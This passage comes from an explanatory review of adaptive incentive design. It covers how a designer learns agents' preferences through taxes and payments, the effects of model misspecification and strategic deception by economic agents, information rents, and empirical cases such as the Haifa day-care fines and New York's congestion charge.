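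Suppose a single firm has a marginal payoff of 12 − 2x before tax, where x is the amount it draws. The designer varies the tax around 3 with a variance of 1, and the firm's marginal cost fluctuates around zero with a variance of 1/4. When the firm draws a lot, usually both the tax and the cost are low. A designer who fits the tax as a linear function of the draw attributes all of the variation to the tax and estimates the marginal payoff as 10.2 − 1.6x. To get a draw of 3 units, the designer then charges 5.4 instead of 6, and the firm draws 3.3 on average.

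Vasileiou and colleagues remove this bias by repeating each probe three times with the same tax, while the cost fluctuates independently. In the example, the designer divides the covariance between the tax and the firm's second response by the covariance between its first and second responses. The fluctuations drop out of both covariances, leaving −0.5/0.25 = −2, the correct slope. The third response is used only to check whether the firm was far enough from its limits for the other two to be usable.

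This version has the same rates of learning and regret, measured against an oracle whose agents face the same fluctuations. The fluctuations must average zero, stay within a known bound and be small compared with the range of possible actions. They must also be independent across the three repetitions, because the bias would return if, for example, a storm raised the firm's costs during all three.

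### When actions have lasting effects

Pollution from several countries can build up in a shared lake, so each country's emissions this year affect everyone's costs in later years. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such problems when the shared state changes linearly with the agents' actions and all costs are quadratic. The designer knows how actions change the state but doesn't know the agents' preferences. At the start of each season, it announces payments that depend on the state and the actions, and the agents settle on an equilibrium in which each has planned its actions for the whole season.

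If the designer knew the agents' preferences, it could make the social optimum the only equilibrium, with taxes and subsidies that add up to zero. It has to estimate the preferences from noisy observations of states and actions, and the noise biases ordinary least squares here too. Zhang, Li and colleagues assume the designer knows the variance of the noise, so it can calculate the expected bias and subtract it without repeating any season.

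The designer also has no separate probing rounds. In season h, it adds a random amount of size h^(−γ) to the incentives that seem best, so the probes become smaller instead of rarer. Probing is less effective here because the designer controls only the payments, so each probe has to change the agents' plans, and then the state, before the designer can learn how the agents value the state. The more variables the state has, the more slowly the probes must shrink.

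With n state variables, the best choice is γ = 1/(4n + 2). The designer's average regret against an oracle with full information is then at most of order H^(−1/(2n+1)) after H seasons, ignoring a very slowly growing factor. The bound on the average gap between taxes and subsidies shrinks more slowly, as H^(−1/(4n+2)). With one state variable, cutting the bound on average regret tenfold takes 1,000 times as many seasons, and with five it takes 100 billion times as many. Actual performance may be better, but the bounds guarantee little for a system with many state variables.

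### Learning from a choice among a few actions

When agents choose from a short list of actions, each response gives an inequality on their payoffs instead of an equation. In the stag hunt, a hunter whose partner hunts hare earns 3 from hare and nothing from stag. If the designer offers 4 for hunting stag and the hunter accepts, the designer learns that hare's advantage is at most 4. If the hunter then refuses an offer of 2, the advantage is at least 2. Each offer can halve the remaining range, so ten offers can narrow a range of 8 to less than 0.01.

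The designer must also know what the partner is doing, which it can ensure by paying the partner enough to make one action best whatever the hunter does. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, by Zhang, Lin, Chen and Sandholm (2025), describes how a designer can use payments and private signals to learn every agent's payoffs to any desired precision, in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the payoff table. This works whether agents repeatedly eliminate dominated actions or follow no-regret rules, although the designer can learn faster in the first case. The designer can then steer no-regret agents towards an equilibrium without knowing their payoffs at the start. However, the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and two actions each, the designer must learn 5,120 payoff differences.

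Learning an agent's preferences is much harder for a designer who cannot pay and can only commit to a random mixture of its own actions. Suppose the designer has 20 actions and gains only if the agent cooperates. The agent cooperates only if the designer mixes almost evenly over a particular set of 10 actions, which the designer doesn't know. If the designer uses any action much more than 10% of the time, the agent guards against that action. In all other cases, the agent stays out. Each mixture can test at most one of the 184,756 possible sets, and a failure shows only that the tested set is wrong.

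The designer could solve this problem quickly with payments. Suppose that when the designer plays a single action, guarding against it earns the agent 9, while cooperating earns 0.01 if the action is in the secret set and −1 if it is not. The designer can play each action in turn and offer 9.5 for cooperation. The agent accepts only if the action is in the set, so 20 offers reveal the whole set.

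*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) studies how a leader can learn the best commitment from an agent's responses. Its method needs many queries when an important response is the agent's best response to only a small range of commitments. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen, Tang and Zuo, 2019) gives new algorithms and hardness results for this problem.

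### When the agent is learning too

A health service might pay a patient to take medication regularly. It can see what the patient does but not how much the patient benefits. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a designer who repeatedly offers one such agent a payment for each of its possible actions. The agent knows its own expected rewards and always picks the action whose expected reward plus payment is highest.

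The designer can learn only the differences between the agent's rewards, because adding the same amount to all of them would not change any choice. The designer therefore cannot tell whether the agent would prefer to leave the arrangement, unless leaving is one of the actions. The designer keeps every set of rewards that is consistent with the agent's past choices and occasionally offers random payments to narrow down the possibilities. After T rounds, the designer's regret against an oracle who knows all the expected rewards is at most of order √(T log T).

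Estimating preferences is harder if the agent has to learn its own rewards by trying different actions. A patient may underestimate a treatment at first and turn down a payment they would later accept. If the designer treated every choice as correct, a single mistake could rule out the agent's true rewards. In *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023), the designer instead looks for the rewards that require the smallest total correction to make the observed choices optimal.

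The designer does not need to know the agent's learning method, but the agent's mistakes must become rarer. The theorem assumes that the probability of a mistake in round t is eventually at most a constant times √(log 2t)/√t. One common learning rule that meets this condition is to usually pick the action that seems best but sometimes try one at random.

The designer must also explore more often than the agent makes mistakes. When it isn't exploring, it pays slightly more than the estimated minimum to allow for errors, and even at best this extra shrinks slightly more slowly than t^(−1/12). The overpayment dominates the designer's regret, which grows roughly as T^(11/12).

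The table compares upper bounds on the designer's average regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. Only the first row uses the square of each round's loss.

| Setting | Average regret | Rounds needed to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous actions, no lasting effects | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Lasting effects, one state variable | H^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| Lasting effects, two state variables | H^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as many |
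| One agent who knows its rewards | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| One agent who is still learning its rewards | T^(−1/12) | A trillion times as many |

### When the model is wrong

These guarantees assume that some version of the designer's model is correct. Suppose a single firm's true marginal payoff from drawing x units is 16 − x², but the designer assumes it is a straight line. The firm draws 4 units without a tax and 2 units at a tax of 12 per unit, so the designer fits the line 24 − 6x. To get a draw of 3 units, the designer sets the tax at 6 instead of the correct 7, and the firm draws 3.16.

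The designer can correct this miss by updating only the constant in its line after each response. It then charges 6.97 in the next round and almost exactly 7 after that. The line becomes accurate at the target, though it is still wrong elsewhere. If the designer instead learns only from random probes across the whole range, more data will not remove the error.

This difference may explain why two sets of simulations had different results. Ratliff and Fiez gave the regulator the wrong functions for the firms' behaviour, and prices still converged to the targets under three different rules for how firms adjust their prices. Their theorems do not cover such cases. Their designer updates its estimates after every response, including those near the target. Vasileiou and colleagues had the designer fit polynomials to costs that were actually trigonometric. The error in the incentives fell at first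 and then levelled off above zero. Their designer updates its estimates only when it probes. With a permanent error, the designer would normally lose a constant amount in every exploiting round, so its regret would grow in proportion to t and its average regret would not vanish.

Repeating each probe three times does not help with error from a misspecified cost function. Vasileiou and colleagues list misspecification as one source of noise in the agents' responses, but their theorem requires the noise to be independent across repetitions, and a fixed mistake in the model is the same in every repetition.

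In the linear-quadratic setting, if the designer used the wrong noise variance, some of the bias would remain in the estimates. The designer would then persistently miss the social optimum, and the taxes and subsidies might no longer balance. The same could happen if the agents' true costs were not quadratic.

A designer that learns a full payoff table doesn't have to assume a formula for the payoffs, but it still needs a correct model of how agents choose. If the hunter in the stag hunt mistakenly refuses the offer of 4, the designer concludes that hare's advantage is more than 4, searches only above that amount, and never finds the true value of 3. Repeating offers would guard against occasional mistakes, but not against a hunter who refuses on purpose to get a better offer later.

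## Agents who mislead the designer or respond in unmodelled ways

A taxed firm can exploit the way the designer learns, just as a hunter does by turning down a good offer to get a better one later. Suppose a single firm earns 12x − x² from drawing x units, and the designer wants it to draw 3. The designer knows that the firm's marginal payoff has the form a − 2x but does not know a, so it first observes the firm without a tax. An honest firm draws 6 units, which reveals that a = 12. The designer then sets a tax of 6 per unit, and the firm draws 3 units and keeps 27 − 18 = 9 per round.

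If the firm draws 5 units in the first round, it earns 35 instead of 36 and looks like a firm with a = 10. The designer therefore sets the tax at 4. A firm with a = 10 would then draw 3 units, so this firm also draws 3 and keeps 27 − 12 = 15 after tax. It loses 1 in the first round and gains 6 in every later round. The target is met and both responses fit the line 10 − 2x exactly, so the designer cannot detect the lie from the data.

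A firm can gain even more from a bigger lie. If it draws 3 units from the start, it gives up 9 once, persuades the designer that no tax is needed, and gains 18 in every later round. This also works against a designer that estimates nothing and only raises the tax whenever the draw exceeds 3.

These lies cost the designer only revenue, since the firm still ends up drawing 3 units. They do more damage when the designer's goal is revenue. Such a designer would charge an honest firm 6 per unit and collect 18. In the long run, the firm's most profitable lie of this form is to act as if a = 8. The designer then charges 4, the firm draws 2 units, and revenue falls to 8. The firm keeps 12 instead of 9.

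### How far deception can go

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, study agents who imitate another type of agent. In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher picks one to raid. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on black-market prices. If the ranger knew the poacher was type A, the ranger would patrol area 1 three quarters of the time and earn 1/2 on average. Against a known type B, the ranger would split the time evenly and earn 0. But a type A poacher gains by acting like type B, because the poacher earns 1 on average against an even split and 0 by being honest. The ranger then earns 0 against either type.

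The ranger can remove the motive for this lie while giving up almost no payoff. Whenever the poacher appears to be type B, the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type B then raids area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by about 0.005. A type A that pretends to be type B must also raid area 2, where it loses 1/3 on average, so it prefers to be honest. The ranger's average payoff rises from 0 to almost 1/4.

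Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can in general get usefully close to the best such plan. The problem becomes tractable if the designer may randomise over strategies for each apparent type and requires that every type prefer honesty. They also show that deception can help the designer. In a prisoner's dilemma where the designer moves first, an agent who pretends to like mutual cooperation can persuade the designer to cooperate, which leaves both better off.

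*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies finite games in which the designer commits to a possibly random action and one agent responds. The agent can imitate any payoffs. It can lead the designer to any outcome that gives the designer at least its maximin value, which is the most the designer could guarantee itself against an agent who only wanted to hurt it. The agent can compute the false payoffs in polynomial time. In one version of the paper's example, the designer would earn 0.9 and an honest agent 0.1. By acting as if it were harder to satisfy, the agent gets 1 and leaves the designer with nothing.

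Agents can also hide what they are able to do. Suppose a project is worth 10 and the agent can complete it at a cost of 2. If the agent always behaves as if the cost were just under 10, a designer who believes this pays almost 10, and the agent keeps nearly the whole surplus of 8. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) proves that an agent can capture the entire surplus this way if the designer cannot verify costs. If the designer can verify them, the agent must incur any cost it claims, but it can still secure at least 1/e of the surplus, or about 37%.

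### What it costs to keep up a lie

In these last two papers, the designer does not suspect the agent of lying, and the agent only has to choose which lie to tell. In practice, maintaining a lie can be expensive. At a tax of 4, the firm in the opening example would earn the most, 16, by drawing 4 units. It draws 3 and earns 15 because drawing 4 would reveal that a = 12. The lower tax is worth 7 to the firm in each round, and maintaining the lie costs it 1.

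Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* that earlier work ignored what agents give up to mislead the designer, because it let them simply report a false type. In their model, an authority offers a traveller a personal subsidy for choosing the greenest option. It infers the traveller's preferences from past choices, which are partly random. A keen cyclist who wants the larger subsidy meant for drivers has to choose the car as often as a driver would.

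Araldo and colleagues show that the cyclist's gain from lying in round t is at most

R√((t − 1)I/2).

Here R is the difference in the cyclist's expected payoff between the largest and smallest subsidies, and I measures how much a single choice can reveal about which type the traveller is acting as. If imitating another type lowers the traveller's payoff by at least C per round, the traveller cannot gain by lying in any round before 1 + (2/I)(C/R)². If C is half of R and I = 0.05, this holds for the first ten rounds.

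They conclude that types who are harder to tell apart leave less room for manipulation, because I is smaller. But an agent also gives up less by imitating a similar type. When two types' choice probabilities are close, C shrinks in proportion to the difference between them and I in proportion to its square, so the number of protected rounds hardly changes if R stays the same.

In a simulation based on real travel choices in London, a traveller did better by being honest than by lying when the authority learned from behaviour, but would have gained from lying if the authority had believed what travellers said. The simulated traveller could only choose one type and imitate it in every round, so a traveller who timed the lies more cleverly might do better.

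Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how much a given amount of lying can cost the designer. The designer uses a fixed affine rule that depends on its estimate of one private number. The agent can depart from its honest responses, but the expected total of its squared departures over T rounds, up to a constant factor, cannot exceed a budget C_T. The designer's regret against a designer who knows the number is then, in the worst case, of order

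max(log T, min(C_T, T)).

No estimator can improve on this order. If the designer could quickly tell two similar agents apart, one could gain by shifting all its actions by a constant to pass for the other. The designer can achieve the bound without knowing the budget by averaging past observations and correcting for its own influence. Average regret tends to zero if the budget grows more slowly than T, but an agent whose budget lets it lie by the same amount in every round can keep average regret above zero.

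A little manipulation can help a designer whose method is biased. In one case, the designer uses only the latest observation, and its estimate averages 46% of the true value. The agent wants the designer to believe the value is three times what it is, so its manipulation raises the estimate toward the true value. A small manipulation budget reduces the designer's regret by about 0.3%, while a larger one increases it by about 6%.

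### Acting slowly on what agents reveal

A designer can also make lying less attractive by delaying the reward for it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider agents who plan ahead but value a payoff in the next round at only γ times the same payoff now, with γ below 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the designer waits D rounds before using a response, an agent can gain at most

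γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

from a lie today. It will therefore never give up more than this to mislead the designer, and a long enough delay makes every response nearly honest.

In the opening example, suppose the designer sets a permanent tax based only on the firm's first draw and introduces it D rounds later. The designer cannot pay subsidies, and γ = 0.9. The table shows the firm's best strategy.

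| Delay in rounds | First draw | Tax | Draw once taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 30 | 3.79 | 1.58 | 5.21 |
| 40 | 5.48 | 4.96 | 3.52 |
| 60 | 5.95 | 5.89 | 3.05 |

A delay of 60 rounds brings the firm close to the target, but the firm goes untaxed for those rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this waste by having the designer try different incentives during the delay, then use the responses in batches. Agents still tell small lies, so the designer also needs a learning method that tolerates small errors. For a seller who doesn't know the demand for its product, the regret is then of order √T + 1/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so delay does not work on agents who care about the future as much as the present.

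In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) study agents who are as patient as the designer. They start from a known result about pricing, which they call the No Learning Theorem. A seller who repeatedly faces the same patient buyer, whose private value never changes, cannot do better than charge the best fixed price in every round.

They then show that pricing is an exception. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that the designer can gain from learning approaches one as the number of possible agent types grows. This is consistent with the result of Birmpas and colleagues because their designer does what is best against the payoffs it thinks it has learned, whereas the designer in Albert and colleagues' paper commits in advance to a plan for using each response, chosen knowing that the agent may lie. Without that commitment,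 the designer faces the ratchet effect, in which agents hold back because good performance now would lead to tougher demands later.

### Paying for honest answers

As in mechanism design, the designer could instead ask agents for their preferences and make honesty their best choice. Sometimes it can do this without getting a worse outcome. Suppose each unit the firm draws causes damage of 6 to others, and the designer wants to maximise the firm's payoff minus the damage. It can charge the firm 6 per unit. A firm with a = 12 then draws 3 units and a firm with a = 10 draws 2, which are the amounts the designer wants. Neither has a reason to lie, because the rate stays the same whatever the firm says or does.

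The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to several agents. Each agent reports its payoffs, and the designer picks the outcome with the highest reported total. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total for the others. If two boats want the only berth in a harbour and value it at 10 and 7, the first gets the berth and pays 7. Reporting honestly is then a best response, whatever the other agents report.

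This guarantee requires that agents can put a monetary value on every outcome and that the designer wants to maximise their total payoff. Araldo and colleagues reject VCG for their problem because the authority in their model wants to limit emissions and similar harms rather than maximise the sum of travellers' payoffs.

A designer who wants revenue has to give some up to get an honest report from the firm. Suppose a is equally likely to be 12 or 10, and the firm earns nothing if it does not fish. If the designer knew a, it could charge a fixed fee equal to the firm's whole profit, which is 36 for a firm with a = 12 and 25 for one with a = 10. But if the designer had to ask, a firm with a = 12 would claim to have a = 10, draw 5 units and keep a profit of 10 after paying the fee. The designer does best by offering two licences and letting the firm choose.

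| Licence | Price | Profit if a = 12 | Profit if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 units | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| Up to 4 units | 24 | 8 | 0 |

When the larger licence is priced just below 28, each firm chooses the licence meant for it. The profit of 8 is the information rent that the designer must leave to a firm with a = 12 to stop it from posing as a firm with a = 10. The designer also limits a firm with a = 10 to 4 units, although 5 would be more profitable. This costs the designer 1 when a = 10 but saves 2 in rent when a = 12. Average revenue is 26, compared with 30.5 if the designer knew a.

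To set these prices, the designer must know which values of a are possible and how likely each is. It must also promise not to use what it learns from the firm's choice of licence. If a firm with a = 12 expected to pay 36 next season, it would buy the smaller licence this season. The designer therefore has to offer the same two licences every season and give up the rent each time.

### Preparing for the worst

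A designer who cannot list the possible types can choose the incentive with the best guaranteed result. In 2015, Gabriel Carroll studied a designer who knows some of an agent's available actions but suspects there are others.

In the earlier hidden-effort example, effort costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose success is worth 10 to the designer, who pays the agent 5 for it. The agent then earns 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 on average by making the effort, so it will switch to an unknown action only if that earns at least 2. Even if the unknown action costs the agent nothing, it must succeed at least 40% of the time to earn that much. The designer keeps 5 from each success, and so keeps at least 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average.

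| Payment for success | Designer's profit if there are no unknown actions | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.87 |

The designer gives up 0.8 in the expected case to raise its guarantee by 0.2. For projects with many possible outcomes, Carroll proved that paying the agent a fixed share of the output gives the best guarantee. Under such a contract, any unknown action that pays the agent well also earns something for the designer.

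This protects the designer against actions it does not know about, but the designer still has to know the cost of at least one action. If the agent had exaggerated the cost of effort, the calculation would start from a false number. Deng and Li contrast this designer, who knows that its information is incomplete, with their own unsuspecting designer.

### Fines for late parents

All these agents, honest or not, add the incentive to a fixed nominal payoff. If people behave this way, penalising an action should make them do it less. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested this prediction at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. For four weeks, they only recorded how many parents were late. Six of the centres then charged 10 shekels per child when a parent was more than 10 minutes late, and dropped the fine after twelve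 weeks.

The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. There was no such increase at the four centres without a fine.

No fixed nominal payoffs for the parents could explain this result. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Suppose being late is worth 15 shekels to a parent, but the guilt feels as bad as losing 20 shekels. Without a fine, the parent arrives on time. If a fine of 10 shekels removes the guilt, the parent comes late, although a fine above 15 would still prevent lateness. A designer who tried only the small fine would wrongly conclude that fines of any size cause lateness.

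Parents may instead have feared a worse consequence, such as losing their place, until the fine showed them that lateness would cost only 10 shekels. Under either explanation, behaviour depends on past incentives as well as current ones. The centres charged nothing for lateness before they introduced the fine and after they removed it, but parents behaved differently in the two periods, so a response map based only on the current fine cannot describe their behaviour.

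The experiment involved one small fine at a few centres, and its data were weekly averages for each centre, which cannot show whether more parents started coming late or the same ones came late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) therefore used the same design with more detailed records in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues re-examined the finding and its explanation with online survey experiments in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Surveys give researchers more control over the situation, but they record what people say they would do rather than what they do.

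### New York's congestion charge

New York's drivers responded to a new charge much as its designer had predicted, at least in total. Since January 5, 2025, drivers of passenger cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan's central business district at peak times, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City’s Congestion Pricing Program*. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the scheme, expected it to remove about 80,000 vehicles a day, or more than 10% of traffic, according to the Cato Institute. In the first year, the MTA counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone, or about 74,000 fewer a day, a fall of 11%.

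The figure depends on the baseline. One MTA measure compares entries with seasonally adjusted traffic from October 2023, according to slides from the US Transportation Research Board (TRB). The slides give a daily reduction of 8% to 14%. The forecast was therefore about right for these charges, but the response to one set of charges is weak evidence of how drivers would respond to much higher or lower ones.

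The table also includes results from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), and *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, a study of ambulance journeys.

| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering, January to October 2025 | −11% | MTA |
| Miles driven in the zone, January to September 2025 | −7.1% | MTA |
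| Taxi and ride-hailing trips in the zone, January to September 2025 | +1.4% | MTA |
| Speed in the zone and on its untolled highways, January to October 2025 | +4.6% | MTA |
| Speed in the zone | +11% | Cook and colleagues |
| Passenger vehicles near the zone's boundary | −21% | *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* |

The two speed figures cover different roads and use different comparisons. The MTA compares 2025 with the year before, while Cook and colleagues estimate the effect of the toll itself.

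Driving in the zone fell less than the number of vehicles entering it did. One likely reason is that taxi and ride-hailing passengers pay only $0.75 or $1.50 per trip, and those trips did not decline. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that these low charges make the scheme relatively ineffective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) found that air pollution in the zone stayed the same or fell slightly.

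The MTA's predictions were less accurate for the surrounding area. The agency had expected trucks and their emissions to move to other boroughs. Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026) reported that researchers at Cornell University found no evidence of this. The researchers suggested that trucking companies may have cut trips or moved them to quieter times of day. The toll for large trucks is $5.40 at night and $21.60 during the day.

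Cook and colleagues found that traffic also sped up outside the zone, especially on roads that many drivers use to reach it. In the earlier three-road example, a toll on one road pushed drivers onto another because the roads were alternatives. A trip into Manhattan uses roads both outside and inside the zone, so a driver who gives up the trip frees space on both. Each untolled trip saves little time, but there are so many that they account for most of the total benefit to drivers.
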